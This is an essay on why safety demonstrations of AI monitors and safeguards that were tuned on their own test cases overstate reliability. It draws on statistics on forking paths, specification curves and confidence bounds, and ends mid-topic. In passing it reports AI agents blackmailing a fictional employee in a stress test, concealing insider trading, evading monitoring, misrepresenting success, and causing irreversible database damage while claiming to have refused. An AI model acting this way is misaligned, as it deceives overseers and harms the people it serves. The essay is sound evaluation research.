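# How much a safety demonstration shows when it was tuned on its own test case

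## What a safety demonstration claims and how it gets tuned

A safety demonstration is a test in which a developer or research group shows a safeguard, meaning any mechanism meant to prevent or catch harmful AI behaviour, working on an AI system. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announced test results from the country's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that developers have made large improvements to their safeguards, but that every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way. Demonstrations often use a single scenario, and the builders have often adjusted the safeguard after it failed there. How much the eventual success shows about other scenarios, other models and real use depends on what they adjusted, how many times, and on which cases.

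Much of the recent work concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. Developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, so they monitor them. A monitor is a system, often another AI model, that reads an AI's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activity and flags what looks harmful. Typically, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how human reviewers inside AI companies then examine what the monitor flagged and judge whether it matters. Governments and outside evaluators also use monitors, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.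 Many of the techniques are new, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says their efficacy and limits are poorly understood.

In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) define a monitor as a language model together with the prompt that instructs it. By that definition, a developer who tries thirty prompts with the same model has tried thirty different monitors.

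A refusal mechanism is training or a filter that makes an AI system decline harmful requests. A common filter is a guardrail model, a separate classifier that labels a request or reply as safe or unsafe before it reaches the AI or the user. A control protocol is a set of rules for using an AI that might be untrustworthy. It combines monitoring, limits on what the AI may do, and human review.

### How to score a monitor

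Suppose a monitor gives each of seven recordings of an agent's work a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The three recordings in which the agent did something harmful score 9, 7 and 4. The four harmless ones score 6, 3, 2 and 1.

The developer now has to choose a threshold. At a threshold of 7, the monitor flags two of the three harmful recordings and none of the harmless ones. Its catch rate, the share of harmful recordings it flags, is 67%, and its false alarm rate, the share of harmless recordings it flags, is zero. At 4, it catches all three harmful recordings but also flags the harmless one that scored 6, so the false alarm rate rises to 25%.

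AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so it doesn't require a fixed threshold. Three harmful and four harmless recordings make twelve pairs, and the harmful recording scores higher in eleven of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

Harmful behaviour is rare, so even a low false alarm rate can mean that most flags are false. If 100 out of 100,000 agent sessions are harmful, a monitor with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false alarm rate will flag 90 harmful sessions and 999 harmless ones. A human reviewer would then find something real in about one flag out of twelve. For this reason, Storf and colleagues use a partial AUROC, which counts only the range where the false alarm rate is below 20%. On their scale, random guessing scores 0.1 and a perfect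 monitor scores 1.0.

Anthropic has published error rates for a monitor in wide use, the one in its coding agent Claude Code. In the agent's "auto mode", the monitor approves or blocks actions that would otherwise need the user's permission. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff. The monitor missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it should not go. Anthropic has since turned auto mode on by default for several subscription plans, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

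### The tuning loop

Developers usually arrive at figures like these through repeated testing and adjustment. They pick a scenario in which the harmful behaviour occurs (the showcase scenario), run the safeguard on it and read through what it missed. Then they change the prompt, the threshold, the training data, or the scoring rule that defines what counts as a catch, and run the safeguard again. When the result looks good, they stop and publish. Tuning means any such change that developers make after seeing how the safeguard did on the test case.

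Storf and colleagues described their tuning process in unusual detail. They wanted monitors that detect scheming, an AI's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. Current models rarely scheme unprompted, so they had language models generate 2,000 recordings, half with scheming and half without. They tried 15 prompts on each of three models. Then, starting from either the best performer or a one-line prompt, they searched the recordings the monitor had got wrong for clues that other monitors had caught. They worked each new clue into five versions of the prompt and kept the one that scored best. They stopped after three rounds because each fix had begun to cause new mistakes elsewhere.

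The loop can improve a monitor substantially. In a side experiment with the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, picking the best of the 15 prompts raised partial AUROC on a held-out test by 0.19 over an untuned prompt. The cases in that test had played no part in building or adjusting the monitor. Heavier tuning afterward mostly brought no further gain on held-out recordings, and sometimes made the monitor worse.

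Other teams work in a similar way. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, split a monitoring prompt of about 281 lines into 15 components, removed or shortened them in various combinations, and scored the results on 1,094 recordings of coding agents. Several components proved unnecessary. Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) warns of circularity, because the scoring rubric inside the prompt had helped to produce the "correct" severity scores, so prompts without the rubric predictably did worse. Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) lists a "number-go-up structure" among the attractions of the field.

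Anthropic tuned the first stage of its monitor on the same 52 real cases that supply the 17% figure. The engineers also decided to hide the agent's messages from the monitor, partly because showing them had lowered performance on those cases. They disclose all this, and report that they tried to fix the remaining misses by rewriting the prompt but found no change that did more good than harm.

Tuning a monitor this way isn't dishonest. Programmers fix a bug and then rerun the test that exposed it, and a safety team shouldn't ship a version that failed. Real cases are also scarce. Anthropic has only 52, because an agent must first attempt something dangerous in a real session and then somebody must notice and label it. With so few, using them all to improve the monitor is reasonable, but it limits what the developer can claim afterwards.

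### Existence claims and reliability claims

To show that a failure can happen, a researcher needs only one genuine instance and may search for as long as it takes to find it. Likewise, a counterexample refutes a mathematical conjecture whether it was the first number someone tried or the millionth.

"This safeguard works" is a claim about cases nobody has seen yet. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) includes an example in its list of claims that independent evaluators could test inside an AI company, which is that monitors would detect a rogue deployment if one occurred there. Catching one agent doesn't establish that. The claim needs a catch rate, measured on cases that resemble future ones. A long search for a version that passes the test weakens the evidence, because the developer has selected that version for passing.

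Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can put a lower bound on an AI system's capabilities but not an upper bound. *Limitations*, a textbook section from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, says more generally that a test can confirm that a behaviour is present but cannot conclusively prove it absent. A claim that a safeguard is reliable is largely a claim of absence, that few harmful cases get through, so it is the harder kind to establish by testing.

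METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) is a collection of agent recordings on which developers can test monitors. METR considers a strong score neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks. The natural examples are few and lack variety, and the prompted ones are often obvious.

### The dispute over contrived scenarios

Researchers have argued about this distinction mainly over tests that show AI systems misbehaving. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (July 2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI compared research on AI scheming to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, which relied on striking anecdotes and lacked control conditions. They also criticised an Anthropic study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee, noting that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the model's goal and put the model under strong pressure. In their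 view, the study showed that models can produce such behaviour but provided relatively little evidence about how prone they are to it or how common it would be in the real world.

The study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, doesn't dispute the method. He explains in *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, that when a model planned to email the chief executive, the team added a line saying the chief executive was on a plane. They kept removing options until the harmful one was the best available. He wanted people to see what the risks look like, and he points out that the model could always have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger adds that their discussion of the work prominently described it as a stress test, far from normal usage.

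This succeeds as a defence of an existence claim. Blackmail in a contrived scenario is still blackmail, and a developer who learns that it can happen has reason to act. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since added four more kinds of failure, including sabotaged code. Summerfield and colleagues themselves cite an earlier paper about a model that traded on an insider tip and then concealed it. That paper called its one example an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about likelihood.

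But José Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge interviewed by Transformer, wants to know how likely the behaviour is, what makes it more likely, and what mechanism produces it. Finding an example by searching for it can't establish how likely the behaviour is. Imagine a team that tries 500 randomly chosen variants of a scenario and publishes the first one that produces the behaviour. If one variant in five produces it, the team is practically certain to find an example. If only one in 500 does, the team still has a 63% chance. The published transcript could look identical in both cases, though the rates differ a hundredfold. Real teams also steer their search towards the behaviour, which further weakens the link between finding an example and how common the behaviour is.

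An estimate of how often a behavior occurs has to start from data closer to ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring and severe misrepresentation of success, each in around 2% of them. These figures are much more useful than a blackmail transcript for deciding how many human reviewers to hire.

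A contrived scenario can therefore be a good existence proof but a poor basis for claims about a safeguard. It is still tempting to use one this way, because researchers who have made a model misbehave on demand already have a case on which to build a monitor and show it working.

### The billing-fault monitor

In an invented example, a company asks a coding agent to fix a fault in its billing system. While fixing it, the agent switches off the logging that would let anyone see what it did. This behaviour is plausible. Storf and colleagues included disabling oversight logs among their test tasks, and the default rules of Anthropic's auto mode block agents from disabling logging.

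The developer collects 20 recordings of the agent misbehaving in this way and writes a prompt for a monitor. The first version misses many of them. The developer rewrites the prompt, runs it on the same 20 recordings, reads the ones it missed, and rewrites it again, trying 30 versions in all. The best version catches 18 of the 20, and the developer announces a monitor that catches 90% of attempts to switch off logging.

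The 18 catches prove that this monitor can catch an agent that disables logging during a billing repair. The announcement gives no false alarm rate, which is a serious omission because a prompt that flagged every session would have caught all 20. Even with that rate, the announcement would leave three questions open.

- **Would the result repeat on fresh recordings of the same scenario?** The winning prompt may owe some of its lead over the other 29 to quirks of these particular recordings, or to luck.
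- **Would it carry over to other scenarios?** An agent might delete backups during a database repair, and nothing in the 20 recordings bears directly on that. Even a monitor built for broad use can do unevenly: Anthropic's missed real overstepping about three times as often as it missed synthetic data theft.
- **Would it hold once the watched model changes, or once an opponent starts looking for a way past it?** Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents, using AISI's tests of frontier models before release. Many of those properties are weakening, some of them faster than the researchers had anticipated. The billing monitor learned its clues from one agent, and that agent's successor may not leave them.

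## How choices made after seeing results inflate success

The developer of the billing monitor tried 30 versions of a prompt on the same 20 recordings and announced the best score, 18 out of 20. Suppose the rewriting achieved nothing, and every version would catch 70% of such recordings in the long run. The chance that a version catches exactly k of the 20 is then C(20, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(20−k), where C(20, k) is the number of ways of choosing k recordings from 20. Adding this up for k = 18, 19 and 20 gives a 3.5% chance that a given version catches at least 18. The chance that at least one of the 30 versions does so is 1 − (1 − 0.035)^30, or about 66%.

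So more often than not, a developer whose rewriting had done nothing would still have a "90%" monitor to announce. On a fresh set of 20 recordings, the winning version should catch about 14. The chance of at least one version scoring 18 or more would have been about 17% with five versions and 97% with 100. A reader who hears only the score can't tell how many versions the developer tried.

### Shared recordings and real differences

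The 66% figure assumes that the 30 versions are independent, but they aren't, because they all read the same recordings. Nearly every version will flag an agent that types an obvious command to stop the logging, and all of them may miss one that hides the change in a long script. The more the versions agree, the fewer separate chances the developer has had to get a high score by luck. If all 30 flagged the same recordings, they would amount to a single version, and the chance of an 18 would fall to 3.5%. The inflation in the billing case is therefore probably smaller than the calculation suggests. Luck can still raise all 30 scores at once if the 20 recordings happen to be easy.

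The versions will also differ in quality, which is why the developer tries several. Suppose 15 of them truly catch 60% and the other 15 catch 80%. If their errors are independent, the winner will almost always come from the better half, so the search helps. But the winner will average almost 19 out of 20 on the original recordings and only about 16 out of 20 on new ones, because its original score was partly luck.

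This arithmetic also leaves out the effect of a developer reading the missed recordings before each rewrite of the prompt. If the new prompt names the exact command from a missed recording, the monitor will probably catch that recording next time, whether or not the clue helps it catch others. That could inflate the result more than chance alone would.

### One analysis can still be one of many

Even a developer who writes one prompt, runs it once and scores it once may not be safe from these problems, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. They write mainly about psychology, where researchers rely heavily on the p-value, the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant, so about one in twenty tests of effects that don't exist should reach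 significance.

Gelman and Loken write the data as y and the analyst's choices as φ. The choices include which cases to exclude, how to code the answers and which groups to compare. An analyst who fixes φ before seeing the data gets the advertised 5% false positive rate. But Gelman and Loken believe that analysts usually run a single test and let the data guide their choice of it, which makes φ a function of y. Different data would have led to a different, equally reasonable test. Since a p-value depends on what would have happened with other data, those other tests affect it even though nobody ran them. This differs from fishing, in which an analyst runs many tests on the same data and reports the best one. Gelman and Loken see no reason to think that researchers regularly do that.

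One of their examples is a 2013 study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink than women at other points in their menstrual cycles. The participants were 100 volunteers from the internet and 24 students. Beall and Tracy combined red with pink, but a difference in either color alone would also have fitted their theory. They counted days 6 to 14 of the cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all the other days. A similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. A pattern only among the students, or only among the older women, would also have made a plausible story.

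Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, which came from earlier research. Gelman and Loken accept this, but argue that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many possible statistical tests. Somebody looking at a single set of data won't notice that they are choosing among those tests, because each step seems to follow naturally from the theory.

They also describe how Nosek, Spies and Motyl checked a result of their own, a large and significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgment. Before publishing it, the three researchers gathered a large new sample and fixed the whole analysis in advance. They estimated that the second experiment had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the first. Its p-value was 0.59, which is no evidence of an effect.

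The same thing can easily happen with a monitor. Suppose a developer tries only one prompt, and it catches 16 of 20 recordings. The developer reads the four misses and finds that in two of them the agent's command failed, so the logging stayed on. It is reasonable to drop these two as harmless, which raises the catch rate from 80% to 89% (16 of 18). If the monitor had flagged those two recordings, the developer would have had little reason to open them and would have reported 90% (18 of 20). Either way, the developer reports a catch rate of about 90% without trying a second analysis or doing anything dishonest. To apply the exclusion rule evenly, the developer would have to check the 16 catches for failed commands too.

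Gelman and Loken expect forking paths to cause little trouble when real differences are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. If a monitor catches 980 of 1,000 harmful recordings and its predecessor caught 400, one or two debatable exclusions won't explain the gap. A demonstration on 20 recordings lacks the protection of a large sample.

### How quickly false positives add up

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used simulation to measure how often such choices produce false positives. They generated random data with no real effect and 20 observations in each group, then let an imaginary researcher make a few common choices of this kind. They ran each scenario 15,000 times and counted how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level. The last column of the table below gives a rough counterpart from safety testing.

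| The researcher's freedom | False-positive rate | Counterpart in a safety demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Report either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% | Two ways of scoring a catch |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first result isn't significant | 7.7% | More runs after a disappointing batch |
| Adjust for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment, or do neither | 11.7% | Adjusting for the length of a recording, or not |
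| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% | Three scenarios, of which the developer shows the best |

These increases compound. The first two freedoms together give a false-positive rate of 14.4%, and adding the third raises it to 30.9%. With all four, a researcher would find a non-existent effect 60.7% of the time. Repeated checking also inflates the rate. Somebody who starts with 10 observations per group, tests again after every new one and stops at the first significant result gets a false positive 22% of the time, even with a limit of 50 per group. Simmons and colleagues also note that having two outcome measures inflates the rate less when the two are closely correlated. The same effect reduces the inflation for the 30 monitors that share 20 recordings.

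They then used these freedoms to reach a conclusion that has to be false, that listening to a song made students younger. According to their dates of birth, students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard an instrumental track (p = 0.040). The short report of this experiment contained only true statements, but it left out a third group who had heard a children's song and ten other questions that the students had answered. It also left out that the experimenters had looked at the results after about every ten participants, and that the difference was not significant (p = 0.33) without adjusting for the age of each student's father.

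Safety demonstrations seldom report p-values, so these percentages don't apply to them directly. The Beatles experiment is relevant mainly because of what the short report left out. Its readers couldn't tell that anything was wrong, and readers of a safety demonstration are in the same position if the developer doesn't mention the prompts and scenarios that failed.

### Rubin's objection

In his 2017 article *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, Rubin objects to counting analyses that nobody ran. He traces the problem to the Neyman-Pearson approach to statistics, which judges a test by how often it would go wrong over many repeated samples. Bayesian methods and the statistician Ronald Fisher's older approach consider only the test the researcher ran and the sample they drew, so in his view they avoid the problem. Researchers who prefer to stay with Neyman-Pearson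 can instead demand stronger evidence by halving the 5% threshold for one fork and quartering it for two.

Rubin's objection applies to the developer who ran one prompt and dropped two recordings, but not to the billing developer, who actually ran all 30 versions. Gelman and Loken had answered part of it in advance. They argue that anyone who quotes a p-value has already agreed to reason about data that didn't occur. Someone who switches to Bayesian methods must still take account of all the data, including comparisons left out of the main result. Simmons and colleagues had rejected stricter thresholds because nobody knows how many of the possible choices contributed to a given finding. They also rejected Bayesian methods as a solution because these give the researcher more choices, including which prior assumptions to use.

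Both of Rubin's remedies can be tried in the billing case because the number of versions is known. Dividing the 5% threshold by the 30 versions gives about 0.17%. If every version catches 70%, each has a 0.76% chance of scoring 19 or more and a 0.08% chance of scoring a perfect 20. So only a perfect score would count as evidence that some version does better than 70%, and 18 falls well short. A Bayesian who started by treating all catch rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely would estimate about 86% after seeing 18 out of 20. One who also knew that the other 29 versions had averaged around 14 would start from about 70% and move much less. Both remedies depend on information about the versions that the developer didn't announce.

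Repeated samples also matter here for a practical reason, since a company that installs the monitor will run it on new agent sessions every day. Rubin's argument works better for existence claims, because nothing the developer might have done differently changes the 18 catches.

### The choices open to a safety demonstrator

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists 31 choices that researchers can adjust when they run experiments on AI agents. A developer demonstrating a safeguard has most of them, and these seven matter a good deal:

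- Which model to use as the monitor, and which model to watch. A developer who tests five monitors can report the best.
- How to word the prompt. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers considerably.
- Where to set the threshold, and whether to report the false alarm rate that goes with it.
- How many retries to allow. If a monitor has a 70% chance of flagging a harmful recording on each reading, and one flag in three readings counts as a catch, its catch rate rises to 97%, provided the readings are independent. A 1% false alarm rate would rise to about 3%.
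- What counts as a success. A flag that arrives after the agent has already switched off the logging could go down as a catch or as a miss.
- Which runs to exclude. Some runs crash, time out or return an unreadable verdict, and the developer can drop them, repeat them or count them as failures.
- Which scenario to show.

Three models, five prompts, three thresholds, two retry policies, three scoring rules, two exclusion rules and four scenarios can be combined into 2,160 different demonstrations. A published report usually describes one of them.

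Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents are especially prone to inflated results because researchers have this freedom and can also try variations quickly and cheaply. Psychologists have plenty of freedom too, but they must recruit and pay participants and get ethical approval, which limits how many variations they can try. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to run, but their fixed test sets and metrics leave researchers fewer choices. With AI agents, another variation takes seconds and costs pennies, and the published paper will probably not mention it if the researcher abandons it.

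### Specification curves

One way to deal with so many choices is to try them all. In a specification curve, the researcher lists the reasonable options at each step, runs every combination (each called a specification), and plots the results from lowest to highest. A grid under the plot usually marks which options produced each result, so a reader can see how many specifications support a finding and which choices it depends on.

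Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, a well-known bias in human judgment in which an irrelevant number pulls a person's estimate towards it. She analysed 2,430 specifications, covering every combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of mentioning the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. For each, she calculated an index that is positive when the anchor pulls the estimate towards it, zero when it has no effect and negative when it pushes the estimate away. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, while the models' results ranged from strongly negative to above 1.0.

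A researcher could therefore have reported that language models share the human bias, that they lack it, or that they have the opposite one. Testing several models wouldn't necessarily have prevented this. Vaccaro points out that a researcher could pick three models from different families that all show the bias and present their agreement as evidence that the result is robust.

Some of this spread is probably real, because the nine models may well differ in how easily an anchor sways them, and the five questions in how well anchoring works on them. A careful study would also average over the questions, which would narrow the range. Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether models are prone to anchoring. The simulation shows how much freedom researchers have to choose a result, but not how often they use it.

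### Six models and 29 choices

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, applied the method to safety tests. The study ran the February 2026 versions of six leading models on four benchmarks, which measure social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise how a model works on a task. ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools, a second scaffold adds a critic that reviews the answer, and map-reduce splits a question into parts, gives the model each part separately and merges the answers. Gringras recorded the main hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, and analysed 60,112 scored evaluations.

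The plan lists 29 choices that an analyst could reasonably make in different ways. The main specification curve varies three of them: which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and whether to count unreadable answers as unsafe or leave them out. Map-reduce significantly lowered measured safety in all 18 resulting specifications, and by 7.3 percentage points in the main analysis. A broader curve varies nine choices, giving 384 specifications, of which 256 involve map-reduce. It significantly lowered measured safety in 233 of those 256.

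ReAct lowered measured safety by only 0.8 points in the main analysis, and its effect was statistically significant in 12 of the 18 specifications. An analyst who ran only one specification could honestly have reported either that ReAct makes models less safe or that it has no detectable effect, depending on the specification. Gringras avoided this problem by deciding beforehand to treat any effect clearly within two points of zero as negligible, and ReAct's effect met that criterion.

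Gringras found much larger swings when he changed the form of the questions. In a separate exploratory experiment, five of the models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, giving 4,400 responses. Measured safety shifted by about 5 to 20 points between the two formats. Models avoided sycophancy in 33.7% of the multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of the open-ended ones, and their score on the bias questions rose from 94.3% to 99.2%. The top-ranked model on sycophancy also changed, from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the multiple-choice form to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-ended form.

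A program read off the multiple-choice answers, while an AI judge scored the open-ended ones. As Gringras says, the gap between the two sets of scores therefore reflects the whole testing procedure and doesn't show that the models became safer. A developer who wants a good score can pick the procedure that gives one, and could gain as much as 20 points without changing the model.

The scoring rule mattered at least as much. An earlier version of the paper used a program that looked for keywords typical of refusals, although the registered plan called for an AI judge. Gringras later followed the plan and compared the two methods on five exploratory findings. The keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. The rate at which sub-tasks leaked information was 39.3% under the keyword rule and 4.4% under the AI judge. For DeepSeek V3.2, an apparent drop of 14.2 points on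 borderline requests became a rise of 3.6 points under the AI judge. The keyword rule tended to mistake long-winded reasoning for partial compliance. Gringras first published results from the wrong scoring method despite having a registered plan, so developers without a plan could probably make similar mistakes.

These benchmarks tested how models answer questions, and nobody has shown that monitors or control protocols are equally sensitive to format and scoring. But evaluating them involves the same kinds of choice, and a developer can test for this sensitivity by scoring the same recordings under two or three defensible rules.

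A specification curve covers only the choices that somebody thought to vary. The main curve in this study held fixed the choices that moved results most, which were the question format and the scoring method. A finding can also hold under every specification and still be partly a product of the test. When map-reduce split up a multiple-choice question, the separate calls to the model usually left out the answer options. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the five models he retested, and none of it for Meta's Llama 4.

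Other errors lie outside the curve. In a side test of ready-made agent software, the program that extracted answers counted the pronoun "I" as a multiple-choice answer, which made two products appear to differ by 48 points on a test of factual recall. Gringras found the mistake by reading the models' replies next to their scores, and the gap shrank to 15 points when he corrected it.

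## How much a few successful runs can prove

Suppose the developer of the billing monitor had written one prompt, run it once on the 20 recordings, scored it by a rule fixed beforehand and caught 18. With no tuning, 90% is an unbiased but imprecise estimate of the catch rate on such recordings. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so the monitor might miss anywhere from one attempt in a hundred to nearly one in three. A monitor with a true catch rate of 68% would still catch 18 or more out of 20 about once in 40 tries, and one with a true rate of 99% would catch 18 or fewer about as rarely.

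When reports of AI tests include error bars, they usually use a simpler formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 18 out of 20, this gives 77% to 103%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. For 20 out of 20, it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova found both faults on a real benchmark of 20 questions (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025). For small tests, they recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. The Wilson interval for 18 out of 20 is about 70% to 97%, so using it instead of the exact interval makes little difference here.

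### When nothing goes wrong

If a safeguard fails on a share p of cases, the probability that it passes n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/n unless n is very small. After 20 runs without a failure, the upper bound is 13.9% (3/n gives 15%), and after five it is 45% (3/n gives 60%).

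Medical researchers face the same problem in early trials. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this bound and warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients came to no harm. They also use it to plan trials. For example, the cancer drug cisplatin can permanently damage hearing in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take a protective treatment alongside it and none loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the true rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%. Seven runs of a safeguard without a failure would support a similarly modest conclusion.

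### Runs of one scenario

These formulas assume that the cases are independent. That may be reasonable for a claim about billing repairs alone, since each recording shows a fresh attempt at the same task. But all 20 recordings come from one scenario, so the assumption isn't reasonable for a general claim about agents that disable oversight.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. Under that assumption, several answers to one question aren't independent draws from the population, and neither are several questions about one passage. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

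By the standard correction survey statisticians use for grouped data, n runs of one scenario count as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent runs, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If ρ is 0, the scenario makes no difference to the outcome and every run counts in full. If ρ is 1, all runs of a scenario turn out the same way and count as one. With ρ = 0.5, 20 runs count as 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here, so a thousand runs of the billing scenario would still count as slightly less than two.

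A value of 0.5 is realistic for some tests of agents. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *ClawsBench*, measured 0.48 in a pilot of simulated office tasks such as sorting email and sharing files. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools and multi-step reasoning. At those values, 20 runs provide as much information as 1.3 to 3 independent runs.

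The correlation can also be much lower. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, the median was 0.08, which would make 20 runs worth about eight independent ones. But that figure pools several models, and scenarios that were hard for one were often easier for another, so the correlation for any single model could be higher.

A developer who has tested only one scenario can't estimate ρ, because that requires comparing the variation between scenarios with the variation within them. *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design* (Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo et al., 2023) criticises a medical trial for the same fault. Researchers gave a new therapy to 41 depressed patients at one hospital and compared them with 41 patients at another. Any difference could have come from the therapy or from the hospitals, and recruiting more patients at the same two hospitals wouldn't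 have shown which.

### Counting scenarios

For a general claim about a safeguard, the developer should therefore count scenarios. Suppose the developer draws them at random from the situations the safeguard will face, tests each one, and sees no failures. The zero-failure formula then gives these bounds:

| Scenarios tested, all passed | Share of scenarios that could still fail (95% upper bound) |
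|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A safeguard that fails in 95% of scenarios still has a 5% chance of passing one drawn at random, so one pass rules out very little. A pass on a showcase scenario doesn't support even that weak conclusion, because the developer chose the scenario instead of drawing it at random.

When the total number of runs is fixed, it is usually better to test more scenarios than to repeat a few. Mustahsan and colleagues divide the variance of an average score into two parts. With n scenarios and T runs of each, the variance is B/n + W/(nT), where B is the variance between scenarios and W is the variance between runs of the same scenario. If nT is fixed, the second part can't change, and only more scenarios will reduce the first. In their example, where B is five times W, 100 scenarios with four runs each give a standard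 error 68% lower than ten scenarios with 40 runs each.

Correcting the error bars for grouping doesn't make them reliable when there are few scenarios. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for the standard correction. Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction produced unreliable intervals on small tests.

### Why each task also needs many runs

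Testing many scenarios once each gives a good estimate of the average but little information about any one scenario. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy, reran 100 scenarios three times with each of three AI assistants. The overall scores were fairly stable, with a standard deviation of about four points or less between repeats, but only 49% to 62% of the scenarios received the same verdict all three times.

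Rare failures can stay hidden for much longer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, using its most probable words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request could also change the risk. For one request, the most harmful of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised Llama's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%.

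*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, August 2026) examined what this variation means for audits of agents. It tested nine models on 20 simulated tasks in customer service and IT support. Each model usually ran each task eight or 16 times, for a total of 2,128 runs. After each run, a program compared the database with its starting state and recorded damage if the agent had made an irreversible change outside its assignment.

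In one task, the agent's instructions were to reopen an incident and move a change request forward. The change request needed a review board's approval, which was not on file, so the agent should have reopened the incident and left the request alone. Models from all six families in the study sometimes caused damage on this task. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 12 of 16 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model tested, did so in 5 of 32.

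No model caused damage on every run of any task, so a single run could miss it. Among the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage in the development set, a single run would have shown no damage 80% of the time on average. For three other models that Khurdi had kept back to confirm the results, the figure was 57.5%, but this is based on only five combinations, short of the minimum of eight that Khurdi had set in advance. At Claude Opus 4.6's damage rate of about 16%, an auditor would need 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5%.

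The paper's title claims more than its data can establish for tasks in general, as Khurdi acknowledges. None of the five combinations failed every time, but by the table's formula, up to 45% of such combinations still could. Khurdi also designed most of the tasks to cause damage on some runs and not others, so the results show how easily one clean run can mislead, but not how common intermittent damage is in ordinary work.

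More runs help only if the scoring detects the damage. In all 12 of its damaging runs on the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B wrote that it had refused, so an auditor who read only its messages would have marked those runs safe. The simulator's checker also passed 21 of the 58 damaging runs on this task, because it checked only the parts of the database that the assignment mentioned.

### What a clean test does to the odds

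In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out how much a test that finds no harm should change someone's mind about deploying a system. The paper is about red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model, but its argument also applies to safeguards if "harm" means a harmful case that gets past the safeguard.

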